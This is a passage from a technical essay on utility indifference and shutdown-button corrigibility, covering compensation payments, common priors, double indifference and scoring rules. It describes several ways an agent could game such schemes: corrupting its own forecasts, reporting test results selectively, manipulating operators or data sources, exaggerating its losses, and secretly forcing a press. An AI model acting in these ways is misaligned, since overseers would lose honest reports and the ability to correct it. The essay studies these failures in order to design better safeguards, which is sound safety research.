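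The overseer and the agent can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann shows this with four equally likely states, which can be called a, b, c and d. To apply his example here, suppose the agent's loss is 20 in a and d and 0 in b and c, and the true state is a. The agent can tell only whether the state is in the pair a and b or the pair c and d, so it estimates its loss at 10 either way. The overseer can tell only whether the state is d. Since it has ruled out d, it estimates the loss at 6.67 and compensates the agent by that amount. Each can work out the other's estimate, but the agent still has a gap of −3.33.

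The overseer and the agent can close this gap by honestly telling each other their estimates. When the overseer announces 6.67, the agent learns that the state isn't d. If the state were c, the agent would now know it and would lower its estimate to 0. Instead the agent repeats its estimate of 10, so the overseer learns that the state isn't c either and raises its payment to 10.

Such exchanges can take many rounds, because nobody can tell from an estimate alone how much evidence is behind it. Aumann gives the example of two people who toss the same coin separately and then compare their probabilities of heads on the next toss. Someone who saw one head would report the same probability as someone who saw three heads and a tail. By Aumann's theorem, if they keep exchanging revised estimates, the estimates will eventually be equal.

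When two parties share a prior, even a hint about the direction of an error is useful. In the blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, the economist Robin Hanson explains that if one ideal reasoner warns another that the listener's future estimate will be too high, the speaker can no longer expect it to be too high, because the listener will correct for the warning. An agent that knows its loss is 20 could say that a payment of 10 is too low. If the parties differ only in their priors, the same warning changes nothing, because the overseer already knew the agent would think so. The agent must also be honest, and it has a reason to lie if its reports can raise its payment.

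### Why betting theorems don't protect the overseer

A correction payment resembles a side bet on the size of the loss, which the agent wins if the payment for a press exceeds the loss it causes. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) give conditions under which private information never leads people to bet. The traders start from an allocation that no trade could improve for everyone, given their beliefs before any private information arrives. None of them likes risk for its own sake. They agree on how likely each signal would be in each state of the world, although they may disagree about how likely the states are. If it is then common knowledge that a trade is feasible and acceptable to everyone, they are all indifferent to making it. This is because the only remaining motive to trade is to win a bet, and the other side's willingness to take the bet is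 evidence that it is a bad one.

In their example, two people consider an even one-dollar bet after a signal from 1 to 5. Each learns only roughly what its value is. When it is 3, both think they have a two in three chance of winning, and naive bettors would both accept. But the second person would recognise a signal of 1 and refuse. So if the first person has learned that the signal is 1 or 2, the second person's acceptance would mean that it is 2. That is bad for the first person, who should therefore refuse. The same reasoning from the other end rules out 4 and 5. The bet can go ahead only at 3, where the chances are in fact even, so a slight dislike of risk prevents it.

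The overseer has no such protection because it can't decline the bet: it has committed to paying its estimate of the agent's loss whenever the button is pressed. An overseer that saw the agent trying to get the button pressed could infer that the loss was 0 and cut the payment, which would remove the agent's motive. But an agent that anticipated this could pretend to resist and collect 20 units despite losing nothing.

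People may also bet willingly when they disagree about what a signal means. Morris (2009), in *Trade and Information*, gives the example of a woman who sees a signal and predicts which of two equally likely states is true. She thinks the signal is right three times in four, and a man who doesn't see it thinks it is right two times in three. He pays her $24 if her prediction is correct, and she pays him $60 if it is wrong. Each expects to gain, she $3 and he $4. More talk won't make either of them refuse the bet, because each already knows what the other thinks.

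### Does rationality require a common prior?

If all rational parties had the same prior, an overseer could treat any difference in belief between itself and a rational agent as a sign of missing evidence, and try to obtain that evidence. Economists disagree about whether rational parties must have the same prior.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that people's utilities are personal but not that their probabilities are. Savage's theory of expected utility, the standard account of rational choice, derives both separately for each person. It requires each person's choices to be consistent, and two people with different priors can both meet that requirement. Morris also argues that people with common priors could never disagree publicly, even if they started with different information, yet apparently rational people seem to do so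 all the time. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, offer some support for allowing different priors, since they regard the choice of a prior as arbitrary when there is no information to base it on.

Public disagreement is weaker evidence of different priors than it seems, and even scientists who argue for decades may share a prior. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four things that Aumann's proof requires to be common knowledge: which prior the parties share, that each of them updates on evidence by the standard rule, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that they update only on truths. Lederman constructs cases in which all four hold but one is not common knowledge, and people with a common prior disagree openly.

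The traditional case for common priors comes from the game theorist John Harsanyi. As Aumann reports it, people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. This is close to asserting the conclusion. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) gives more of an argument, based on what people should think about where their priors came from. Suppose a woman is more optimistic than her sister only because of a random draw of genes. She has no reason to think she would have drawn the optimistic gene in a world where optimism was more accurate, so it seems irrational for her to stay more optimistic.

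Hanson formalizes this by imagining a person's beliefs before she learns which priors she and everyone else will receive. Once updated on who received which prior, these earlier beliefs should match her actual prior. Anyone who keeps a prior different from other people's must therefore believe that their own came from a process that tracked the truth, and that other people's priors tracked the truth only to the extent that they varied with their own. People who agree closely enough about the origins of their priors must then have the same prior.

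The argument has some force for an artificial agent, whose prior might have come out differently after a slightly different training run. It gives the agent a reason to doubt its prior, but it doesn't specify which one to adopt instead. The overseer may also have good grounds for thinking that its own model came from a better process, but an agent that didn't accept those grounds would still disagree. Hellman records a more practical defence, that a theory without common priors can produce almost any result. That is a reason for economists to assume common priors in their models, but it doesn't make an agent share its overseer's prior. It is safer to follow Morris and design indifference schemes that allow for different priors.

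An overseer will find it hard to tell from the agent's answers whether a gap between their estimates comes from evidence or from priors. Morris's 2009 lecture describes a test by the economist Dov Samet that uses a series of expectations about expectations. The series starts with the agent's estimate, followed by the agent's expectation of the overseer's estimate, then the agent's expectation of what the overseer expects the agent's estimate to be, and so on. In the example where the agent knows that the loss is 20 and the parties share a prior, the series starts at 20 and then stays at 10. With different priors that both parties know, it alternates between 16 and 10 forever. The test needs the whole infinite series. Lipman (2003) showed that, over any finite number of steps, a common prior implies only that the parties agree about what is possible, so private information could in principle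 account for the agent's answers however many questions the overseer asks.

### Limited computation and missing concepts

Two parties with the same prior and evidence can still disagree if one reasons badly or runs out of time. Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of errors in calculating probabilities, by which he meant systematic biases rather than slips in arithmetic. Standard models of belief leave this out because they assume that reasoners immediately see every consequence of what they know.

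Suppose the loss is 20 if the billionth decimal digit of pi is even and 0 if it is odd. Both parties know what pi is, so neither has evidence the other lacks. If the agent has calculated the digit and the overseer hasn't, the overseer sets the compensation at 10 and the agent has a gap of +10 or −10, just as if it had private information. The overseer can correct this if the agent shows its working, or if the overseer finds the time to do the calculation.

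Shortcuts cause more lasting trouble, because their errors tend to go in a direction that the agent can predict. An overseer that simulates the agent's plans only one month ahead will undervalue every project whose benefits arrive after a year. The agent can tell that it will be compensated too little for abandoning such a project, even without calculating the project's exact value. An overseer with more computing power than the agent can still have this kind of bias, and so violate the unbiasedness condition.

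Lederman quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's conclusion that "complexity is not a major barrier to agreement", which brings back the question of where different priors come from. But Aaronson's conclusion is about the effort needed to reach agreement from a common prior, so a crude simulation of the agent's prospects can still be inaccurate.

A fuller solution would need estimators that are unbiased in the required sense despite their limits. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies heuristic estimators, which are hypothetical algorithms that take a mathematical expression and a set of formal arguments about it, and return an estimate of the expression's value. ARC is looking for a counterpart to the law of iterated expectations that such an algorithm could satisfy. A counterpart would apply most directly to a single estimator that receives more arguments over time, and we would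 still have to reconcile an overseer and an agent with different estimators.

The two world models may also divide the world differently. Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, distinguish this from having different priors. Different priors place almost no limit on how far people's beliefs can diverge, whereas people who reason from different models still base their beliefs on data about the events they consider relevant.

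Being anchored to data doesn't remove the gap, however. Suppose the overseer's model has a single category, "maintenance work", for two kinds of job that the agent distinguishes. The agent loses nothing if it is interrupted during the first kind and 20 units if it is interrupted during the second. If the two kinds are equally common, the overseer will record an average loss of 10, which is correct however much data it collects. The agent knows which job it is doing, so it seeks a press during the first kind and resists one during the second. Telling the overseer which kind it is doesn't help, because its model has no variable for the distinction. Somebody would first have to add one, and would need some reason to suspect that it was missing.

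## When the agent can change the forecasts that set the payment

The gaps described so far disappear if the agent's own estimator calculates C, as Armstrong and O'Rourke require. The agent is then indifferent to the press, but it now has an incentive to change its own estimator, because a high forecast of u and a low forecast of v earn it a large payment.

In London, the device would ask Bob how long each journey will take and pay him according to his answer. Bob can't lie to it, but he can choose which travel app to check before Alice presses the button. If he picks one that adds 15 minutes to every trip to St Paul's, he will sincerely report a loss of £25 when he stands to lose £10. For this to work, he would have to forget why he chose the app, which is hard for a person. This might be easier for a software agent, which could retrain or rewrite the part of itself that makes forecasts.

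### The coin example

Armstrong works through a small example with a coin toss in the forum post *Example of double indifference*. The agent's normal goal u is worth 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and its corrected goal v is worth 1 on tails and 0 on heads. A press is certain to come before the toss. Before the press, the agent can swap its estimator for another. Its present estimator gives heads a probability of 1/2, the alternative gives heads a probability of 1, and the present one predicts the alternative's forecasts exactly.

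If the agent keeps the fair estimator:

C = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the expected total is 0.5 + 0 = 0.5

If it switches to the one that is certain of heads:

C = 1 − 0 = 1, and the expected total is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5

The 0.5 in the second total is the fair estimator's forecast of v, because the agent is still using that estimator when it chooses. The agent expects to believe later that heads is likelier, and to receive a payment based on that belief, even though it doesn't now think heads has become any likelier. The argument holds whether or not the coin is fair.

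The later estimator has replaced the overseer's model. The agent currently expects to lose 0 from correction and to receive a payment of 1, so it has created a gap of +1 in its own favor. If the probability of a press is q, the swap has an expected value of q to the agent.

The swap also restores the agent's motive to seek a press. In an earlier post, *double corrigibility better corrigibility*, Armstrong notes that changing the estimator in this way benefits the agent only if a change of goal is coming, and that the altered agent will probably be indifferent to that change again. Once the heads estimator is installed, the agent expects 1 with or without a press. But while it is still planning the swap, it would want to ensure a press first.

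### What bad beliefs cost

To test whether an agent would avoid making itself stupid, Armstrong adds a decision between the press and the toss. The agent may bet on tails, and the result counts towards whichever goal the agent has by then. Suppose the stake is 1 and the bet returns 3 if the coin lands tails. The fair estimator values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and takes it, while the heads estimator turns it down.

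Keeping the fair estimator is now worth 1.0, since the bet adds 0.5 to both u and v and leaves C at 0. Switching is still worth 1.5, so the agent damages its estimator even though it knows this will make it pass up a good bet. If the press has probability q, switching is worth 0.5 + q, so the agent prefers switching whenever q is above one half.

In an earlier post, Armstrong expects the agent to distort its estimator only a little, because it still needs the estimator to make good decisions. This need may not limit the damage much. In the coin example, the same belief sets the payment and guides the bet, but a careful agent could distort only the forecasts that no later decision uses. Shutdown is an ideal case for this, because an agent that has shut down makes no more decisions, and nobody can check its forecast of what it would have achieved by carrying on. Its estimator could be far too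 optimistic about that outcome and still be accurate about everything else.

The agent can change the forecasts without doing anything as drastic as rewriting its own code. Any practical estimator is an approximation that the agent keeps revising, and each time the agent chooses what data to learn from or which shortcut to use, it could pick the option that raises its payment.

### A second payment

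Armstrong's remedy, double indifference, adds a payment D for the change of estimator. Suppose the agent uses estimator i and is considering a switch to estimator j. Let L_i be the loss from correction that estimator i forecasts for an agent acting on j, and let C_j be the correction payment that j will calculate. If a press is certain, the first version of the payment is:

D = L_i − E_i[C_j]

This cancels the correction payment the agent expects to collect with its new estimator and replaces it with the one its old estimator would have set. For the heads estimator, L_i is 0 and C_j is 1, so D is −1 and the agent no longer profits from switching.

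If the chance of a press is q, both terms are multiplied by q, and D equals −q × g, where g is the gap that the switch creates. The agent's expected total is then:

E_i[u | no press; j] + q × g + D = E_i[u | no press; j]

The agent now ranks estimators by how much u its present beliefs lead it to expect from using each one if no press came. It protects a good estimator because it expects to make worse decisions with a bad one. If no bet is on offer, the fair estimator and the heads estimator are both worth 0.5, so the agent has no reason to switch estimators or to keep the one it has.

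The second payment must not stop the agent from improving its estimator, and Armstrong includes a third estimator to check this. It predicts each toss and is nearly always right. Its only mistake is sometimes predicting heads when the coin will land tails. Suppose this happens once in ten tosses. The estimator then predicts heads six times in ten and tails four times, and its tails predictions are always right. The agent takes the bet on those four tosses and gains 2 each time, an average of 0.8 per toss. The correction payment is 1 when the estimator predicts heads and −1 when it predicts tails, which averages 0.2.

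The table gives the values by the fair estimator's reckoning, with a press certain and the bet available.

| Estimator in use at the press | v, including the bet | C | Total without D | D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the coin as fair | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Certain of heads | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Right nine times in ten | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.3 |

Without D, the agent values false certainty just as highly as real foresight, but adding D makes it adopt the estimator that is usually right. The deduction of 0.2 removes the agent's gain from that estimator's bias towards heads and leaves its gain from better betting. An estimator without this bias would be sequentially unbiased, as described earlier, and would need no D.

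### Why later payments have to be subtracted

The first version of D has a loophole of its own. Suppose the agent adopts the heads estimator for a while, having first arranged to restore the fair one before the press. It will be using the fair estimator at the press, so C will be 0 and the agent won't be charged for the first switch.

At the second switch, the heads estimator calculates D. It forecasts that the agent will lose 1 from correction and receive 0 from the fair estimator, so it awards the agent 1. The agent can foresee all this from the start. One round trip gains it 1 unit, and ten would gain it 10. The round trip doesn't lead the agent to make bad decisions, because it has its good estimator back in time for the bet.

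Armstrong closes the loophole by subtracting the later payments of the same kind:

D = L_i − E_i[C_j] − E_i[all later D]

The first switch now carries a charge of 1, which cancels the award for switching back. Each D depends only on later Ds, so the definition is recursive but not circular.

Neither payment gives the agent a reason to preserve the system that makes the payments. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a fully compensated agent would be content to delete itself and hand control to a new agent that pursues u permanently. They suggest a payment of E[u] − (1 − ε) × E[v], where ε is a small fraction. Like Holtman's underpayment, this gives the agent a small stake in v, so it prefers to preserve the payment system, but is also willing to sacrifice some u for v. For example, it would choose an action worth 1 unit of v over one worth ε/2 units of u.

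### Convergence and self-reference

The recursion is safe if there is a last change of estimator to start from. If the agent might change its estimator at every step for ever, the later payments may not add up to anything finite. Suppose the agent discounts each further step by a factor γ, that the terms of D other than later Ds never exceed some size B, and that no D exceeds M. A single D could then be as large as:

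B + M × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = B + M × γ / (1 − γ)

This guarantees a finite M only if γ is below one half. An agent with such a low γ would value a reward two steps away at less than a quarter of an immediate one, which is too short-sighted for most long projects. The payments might still converge for a more patient agent, but that needs a separate argument. According to *double corrigibility better corrigibility*, even the ordinary correction payments, summed over many changes of goal, are certain to be finite only if there are limits on the utility functions and some discounting. Armstrong expects them to be finite in practice, since most of the terms cancel.

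Self-reference is the other unresolved difficulty, because to calculate D, an estimator has to forecast both what another estimator will say and what it would say itself. The coin example avoids this by letting the fair estimator know the other's forecasts exactly, a simplification Armstrong calls illegitimate in general. A reader of the post asked whether a third layer of compensation might be needed when one estimator can't reproduce another's values. The reply was that the scheme doesn't assume it can, though that assumption would make everything much simpler.

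Armstrong's formula is also hard to apply in practice, because almost any action can alter the estimator indirectly, and the formula has to weigh every action by the chance that it will. In addition, D cancels only the advantages that the current estimator can predict. That is enough for an agent that plans, because it won't pursue a gain it doesn't expect. But an agent that learns by trial and error could stumble on a distortion that increases its reward, and then repeat it.

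*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) avoids the second payment differently. Its scheme delivers the reward after the agent has chosen an action but before it carries the action out, so the agent gains nothing by changing its beliefs afterwards.

### An overseer's model that learns from the agent

Given these difficulties, an overseer might go back to calculating C from its own model, which the agent can't rewrite. The agent can still influence that model through its reports, because the model needs new information to stay current, and much of what the overseer could learn about the agent's prospects will come from the agent. By the formula for the agent's total, any report that raises the gap by one unit gains the agent q units, so the agent benefits from raising the model's forecast of u and lowering its forecast of v.

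The agent could change the forecasts without lying. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes how an agent that learns its values by asking people questions could steer the answers. It could choose whom to ask, ask people when they are tired, or use leading questions and ambiguous wording. The same methods would work on the people who supply data to an overseer's model.

A simpler way for the agent to raise the payment is to choose which results to show. Suppose again that the loss from correction is 0 or 20 with equal probability. The agent runs three independent tests, each right 80 percent of the time, and shows the overseer one result. An overseer that thinks there was only one test pays 16 for a result of 20 and 4 for a result of 0, as before. The agent shows a result of 20 if it has one, which happens 99.2 percent of the time when the loss is 20 and 48.8 percent of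 the time when it is 0, or 74 percent of the time overall. The average payment is therefore 0.74 × 16 + 0.26 × 4 = 12.88, although the average loss is 10.

An overseer that knows about all three tests and how the agent chooses among them can allow for the selection. It pays 13.41 for a result of 20 and 0.31 for a result of 0, which averages 10. This is the standard result for people who share a prior. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explain that evidence can't shift a listener's average belief away from the prior, so a speaker gains nothing by persuasion unless the payoff curves upwards in the listener's belief, and here it is a straight line.

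A payment that is correct on average doesn't make the agent indifferent once it has seen the test results. If one test indicated 20 and two indicated 0, the agent expects to lose 4 if the button is pressed but will be paid 13.41, so it tries to get the button pressed.

When the priors differ, the agent can gain from the overseer's ignorance even if it has no private results to hide. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik et al., 2020) considers a speaker who wants the listener's estimate to be high, when the listener's prior estimate is already higher than the speaker's. Under the paper's conditions, which the following example meets, the speaker prefers the listener to see less informative evidence. Suppose the agent gives a loss of 20 a probability of 0.2 and the overseer gives it 0.5. The agent expects to lose 4 and receive 10, a gap of +6. If the overseer sees the result of a test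 that is right 80 percent of the time, the agent expects to receive only 7.84, so it would rather the test didn't take place.

With the priors reversed, the same test raises the payment the agent expects, as in the earlier example, so the agent would want it to go ahead. An overseer that relies on the agent for evidence will therefore learn when it has underpaid but not when it has overpaid, and its errors will come to favour the agent.

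An agent can also mislead the model through its behaviour. Suppose Bob's device learns travel times from his past journeys. One evening he dawdles for ten minutes on the way to St Paul's, which costs him £10, and the device adds five minutes to its estimate for that journey. If Alice presses the button every other evening on average, the extra £5 per press is worth £2.50 an evening, and Bob recovers the £10 after four evenings. The longer the device takes to correct its estimate, the more he makes. This may harm the overseer more than any error in C, because people will probably consult the same model when deciding whether a correction is worth making.

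The overseer could freeze its model before the agent can influence it, and accept the gaps that appear as the model ages. It could also extend double indifference by charging the agent for each report's effect on the payment, but the charge has to equal the gain the agent itself expects, so the overseer would again need access to the agent's forecasts. A third option is to adapt Armstrong and O'Rourke's method for rewards that depend on events the agent can influence, which replaces the actual event with an estimate of what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. C would then depend on what the overseer's model would have learned from an agent with a fixed way of reporting. The agent couldn't raise C by reporting selectively, but somebody would have to estimate what the model would have learned, and the agent would have to agree with that estimate. The overseer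 could also target the reports directly, by using proper scoring rules to pay the agent for accurate forecasts.

### No reason to keep the overseer informed

Even if the agent had no influence over the payment, an indifference scheme wouldn't make it a good source of information. A perfectly compensated agent ignores the chance of a press, and telling the overseer about a problem matters mainly because it changes that chance. The agent won't give an explanation that reduces u even slightly, and will give a misleading account if doing so slightly increases u.

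Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt make this failure precise in *Human Control*. They call a person vigilant if that person requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue is worse than stopping it, given the information the person has. Obedience to a shutdown request protects people only if they are vigilant. To prove that an indifferent agent is safe, Carey and Everitt have to assume, among other things, that the best way to pursue u happens to leave people vigilant.

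Their counterexample has an agent that can manipulate its operator at the start. The operator is equally likely to want shutdown or not, and without manipulation asks for shutdown exactly when they want it. A manipulated operator may fail to ask. Manipulation also brings the agent a small extra reward, and any positive amount is enough to make an indifferent agent manipulate the operator. The agent then obeys whatever instruction it receives. When the operator wanted shutdown but didn't ask for it, the outcome is worth −4 to them. On average the policy is worth −1/4, compared with 0 for an agent that simply shuts down.

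A variant called causal indifference fails in the same example. That agent plans both for a world in which someone outside has imposed a shutdown instruction and for one in which nobody has. It therefore prepares for shutdown and avoids building other agents that can't be shut down, whereas an ordinary indifferent agent might build them. But it treats the instruction as something its actions can't affect, so it still has no incentive to help the operator choose well.

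Carey and Everitt propose making vigilance a hard constraint on the agent, but their definition of vigilance refers to what the person truly values, and designers who could write that down would have much less need for a shutdown button. As partial substitutes, they suggest having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, or training the agent to describe the consequences of its plans. Hudson relies on the agent's original goal, which would have to value keeping people informed. The overseer would then learn about mistakes in u only if the part of u that rewards informing people was correct.

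## Asking the agent for its forecasts and scoring the answers

An overseer that can't read the agent's forecasts could ask for them and calculate the correction payment from the answers. Honest answers would close the gap, because the agent's own estimates would set the payment. But if the payment is the agent's stated forecast of u minus its stated forecast of v, the agent gains an average of q units for each unit it exaggerates the difference, where q is the probability of a press. The same is true of reports that feed the overseer's model. If nobody checks the answers, the agent will claim the largest loss it can.

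Suppose the device in London asks Bob how much he would earn at each landmark and accepts any answer from £0 to £120. Bob says £120 for Tower Bridge and £0 for St Paul's. A press would then pay him £120 for a loss of £10, so he sets off to find Alice.

The obvious remedy is to compare the agent's forecasts with what happens and penalise it for errors.

### The quadratic rule

A proper scoring rule pays a forecaster so that no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every false report has a lower one. The simplest example is the quadratic rule. If the forecast is r and the outcome turns out to be x, the score is:

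−b × (x − r)²

The weight b sets how much errors matter. If the forecaster's belief about x has mean m and variance s², the expected score is:

−b × (r − m)² − b × s²

The report affects only the term containing r, which is zero when r equals m. Suppose an agent thinks a project will yield 90 or 110 units with equal probability, and b is 0.05. A forecast of 100 is wrong by 10 either way and scores −5. A forecast of 110 is right half the time and wrong by 20 the other half, so it scores −10 on average.

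The quadratic rule elicits only the mean of a belief, which is all the correction payment requires. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) traces the study of eliciting such summaries, rather than whole beliefs, to work by Savage in 1971. It also shows that some summaries can't be elicited this way. For instance, no scoring rule will reliably elicit the narrowest range that contains a given share of the probability.

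The standard results assume that the forecaster cares only about the score and can't affect the outcome. An agent facing correction also cares about the compensatory reward that its forecasts determine, and much of what it forecasts results from its own actions.

### What a scored agent reports

Let the agent report r_u as its forecast of u without a press, and r_v as its forecast of v after one. Its true expectations are m_u and m_v, with variances s_u² and s_v². After a press it receives r_u − r_v, and the overseer scores whichever forecast it can check. The agent's total is:

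u − b × (u − r_u)², if there is no press

v + r_u − r_v − b × (v − r_v)², if there is a press

Assume for now that the reports don't affect u, v or q. The expected total is then:

(1 − q) × [m_u − b(r_u − m_u)² − b s_u²] + q × [m_v + r_u − r_v − b(r_v − m_v)² − b s_v²]

Raising r_u slightly gains the agent q per unit through the payment and costs it 2b(1 − q)(r_u − m_u) per unit through the score. The gain and the cost balance at:

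r_u = m_u + q / (2b(1 − q))

Lowering r_v also gains q per unit, and costs 2bq(m_v − r_v), so the agent reports:

r_v = m_v − 1 / (2b)

Together, the two errors overstate the agent's loss by:

q / (2b(1 − q)) + 1 / (2b) = 1 / (2b(1 − q))

The agent always gains from some exaggeration, because its compensation rises in proportion to the error while the penalty rises with the square of the error. When the error is small enough, the penalty is close to zero and smaller than the gain.

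In the earlier example, the agent expected 100 units of u without a press and 5 units of v after one, so its true loss was 95. If the chance of a press is 0.2 and b is 0.05, it reports 102.5 and −5, and its payment would be 107.5, which is 12.5 too much. If b is 0.5, it reports 100.25 and 4, and the overpayment falls to 1.25.

The overstatement grows as a press becomes more likely, because the overseer is then less likely to be able to test the forecast of u. With b at 0.5, the overstatement is 2 units when the probability of a press is 0.5, 10 units at 0.9, and 100 units at 0.99. An agent that is certain of a press expects no penalty for any forecast of what it would have achieved without one.

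The overseer could try to subtract the overstatement, but would also have to find out the agent's estimate of q. The overstatement depends on that estimate, though not on what the agent believes about u and v.

### Why heavier scoring makes shutdown attractive

Raising b makes the agent more honest, but it has a side effect. Even an honest forecaster can't predict noise, so the agent loses b × s_u² on average if there is no press and b × s_v² if there is one. A press is therefore worth an extra:

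b × (s_u² − s_v²)

Shutting down is usually more predictable than carrying on. Suppose u has a variance of 100, as when the project is equally likely to yield 90 or 110, and v has a variance of 4, as when shutdown is equally likely to be worth 3 or 7. To make a press certain rather than impossible, an honest agent would give up 4.8 units of u if b is 0.05, and 48 units if b is 0.5.

The overstated payment also makes a press more attractive to the agent, although the penalties for false reports offset part of this effect. At b = 0.05, the agent collects 12.5 too much after a press but expects to lose 5 for its false forecast of v. Without a press, it expects to lose 0.3 for its false forecast of u, so the overpayment net of penalties makes a press worth about 7.8 more to the agent. The next table adds the two effects for q = 0.2.

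| Weight b | Loss overstated by | Gain from a press through false reports | Gain from a press through predictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.5 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 12.6 |
| 0.064 | 9.8 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 48 | 48.8 |

The middle row shows the best the overseer can do in this example by adjusting the weight b, which still leaves the agent with a motive of about 12.2 units to seek a press. A badly informed overseer might do better by using its own forecast instead of the agent's, as long as that forecast is within 12 units of the true loss.

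Noise also affects how the agent does its job. If b is 0.5 and a press is very unlikely, the agent expects a penalty of about 50 for a project with a variance of 100, so it would prefer a guaranteed 51 units of u to a project with that variance and an expected 100 units.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. The x² in the quadratic score can't depend on the report, so the overseer can leave it out and honesty will still be optimal. The score becomes:

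b × (2rx − r²)

An honest forecaster now expects a score of b × m², which no longer depends on variance. But the agent prefers whichever outcome has the larger forecast. If b is 0.05 and the forecasts are 100 without a press and 5 with one, an honest agent would expect a press to lower its score by almost 500 units, and would strongly resist correction.

Every strictly proper rule creates some preference of this kind. For any fixed report, the expected score is a linear function of the forecaster's belief. Honest reporting gives the highest expected score for each belief, so an honest forecaster's expected score is the maximum of these linear functions, which is convex. Strict properness makes it strictly convex, so it can't be constant, and some beliefs must give higher expected scores than others.

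### A forecast that nobody can check

The agent's claim about u affects the payment only after a press, when the overseer can no longer check whether the claim was true. The problem gets worse if the overseer also uses the forecasts to decide whether to press.

Othman and Sandholm studied this problem in 2010 for a decision maker who asks an expert how likely each available action is to succeed, then takes the action with the highest forecast. Suppose the true chances are 50 percent for one action and 25 percent for another, and the quadratic rule has a weight of 1. If the expert reports both chances honestly, the decision maker takes the better action and the expert's expected score is −0.25. If the expert instead forecasts 20 percent for the better action and 25 percent for the other, the decision maker takes the other action and the expert's expected score rises to −0.19. The false forecast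 halves the chance of success, and the decision maker never learns that it was false.

No scoring rule can be strictly proper when a fixed rule picks the action from the forecasts. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes Othman and Sandholm's partial solution. If the decision maker always takes the action with the highest forecast, the score 2rx − r² makes honesty optimal, and strictly so for the action taken. Here r is the forecast probability that the action taken will succeed, and x is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. An honest expert's expected score is the square of that action's chance of success, so the expert also wants the decision maker to take the action most likely to succeed.

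This works because the expert and the decision maker want the same choice. But an overseer usually presses a shutdown button because it has come to distrust the agent, so it can't promise to press only when the agent's forecast is higher for shutdown than for carrying on.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a traffic forecaster. If jams on Route A are hard to predict, the forecaster can announce a terrible one there. All the drivers then take Route B, where traffic is easy to predict, and nobody can test the false forecast about Route A. They also prove that no ordinary scoring rule is proper for every way in which forecasts might influence a decision. In their proof, a decision maker picks the predictable option only after receiving one particular false forecast about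 it. A forecaster who knows this will give that forecast, even though it is false for the option the decision maker then takes.

Software agents can sometimes learn this kind of manipulation by trial and error. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated a decision maker who chooses between two urns and wants one of the red type, in which two thirds of the balls are red. An agent draws a ball from one urn and reports the chance that each urn is of the red type. The agent earns a score for improving on an earlier forecast, so it does better if the decision maker opens the urn the agent drew from.

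When the decision maker always opened the urn with the higher forecast, most agents still learned to report accurately, even though this earned them less. Others learned to understate one urn's chances after drawing a red ball from the other. No agent learned to do this after drawing a blue ball. Changing the decision would then require a much larger lie, and smaller lies only lower the score, so agents that learn in small steps don't find it. An agent that plans ahead could find it easily.

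### Deciding some corrections by lottery

Chen and Kash solve the problem of untested forecasts by having the decision maker choose actions at random, with a known, positive probability for each. Their scoring rule divides the score for a forecast by the probability of the action it concerns. If the overseer tests a forecast only one time in five, the penalty for an error is five times as large when the forecast is tested.

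For the button, the overseer would announce q, collect the forecasts and then draw lots. The penalty becomes b × (u − r_u)² / (1 − q) without a press and b × (v − r_v)² / q after one. The probabilities cancel when the agent takes the average, and its expected total is:

m_u + q × (overstatement of the loss) − b(r_u − m_u)² − b(r_v − m_v)² − b(s_u² + s_v²)

The agent now raises r_u by q / (2b) and lowers r_v by the same amount, which overstates its loss by q / b. If q is 0.2, the overstatement is 4 units when b is 0.05 and 0.4 units when b is 0.5. The variances no longer multiply q, so the agent has no reason to prefer the more predictable outcome, and the overseer can raise b without making shutdown attractive.

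Chen and Kash assume that the expert has no stake in the decision. The agent does have a stake, which causes the remaining overstatement. In this simple model, the overseer can correct for the overstatement because both sides know q and b. Deducting the full q / b would make the payment accurate, but the agent would then lose slightly if a press became more likely, because it also expects penalties for its false reports. Deducting half as much, q / (2b), leaves an overpayment that offsets those expected penalties, so the agent's expected total doesn't depend on q.

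With this lottery, the overseer can't always act on its own judgement. If it sets the odds of a press at nine in ten, it must let the agent carry on one time in ten, even when it is sure that this is a mistake. If carrying on would lose 50 units, the average loss from the lottery is 5 units. Similarly, Wang and Pfeiffer's decision maker opened the less promising urn one time in ten and divided the scores by these odds. The agents quickly learned to report accurately, but the decision maker found fewer red-type urns than it would have by always following the same forecasts.

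Making one outcome rare reduces this loss but requires very large penalties. Armstrong's wire, which has a tiny chance of blocking the overseer's signal, could serve as the lottery. Suppose it blocks one signal in a thousand, b is 0.5 and u has a variance of 100. If the signal is blocked and the agent carries on, the average penalty for an honest forecast is 50,000 units, which is 500 times what the project is worth. The overseer loses nothing by imposing this penalty, but an agent that could make the wire perfectly reliable would gain 50 units on average.

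More generally, the agent must not be able to interfere with the draw. With q at 0.2 and b at 0.5, the agent expects to lose about 62.5 units to the score without a press and about 10 after one. The average is correct only if the lottery uses the odds the overseer announced. Under those odds, the agent expects to lose about 52 units, so it would gain about 42 if it could secretly force a press. The overseer also has no guarantee that the method will work if people decide as usual and q is estimated afterwards. Boeken and colleagues note that it is unclear whether anyone can estimate these weights without bias.

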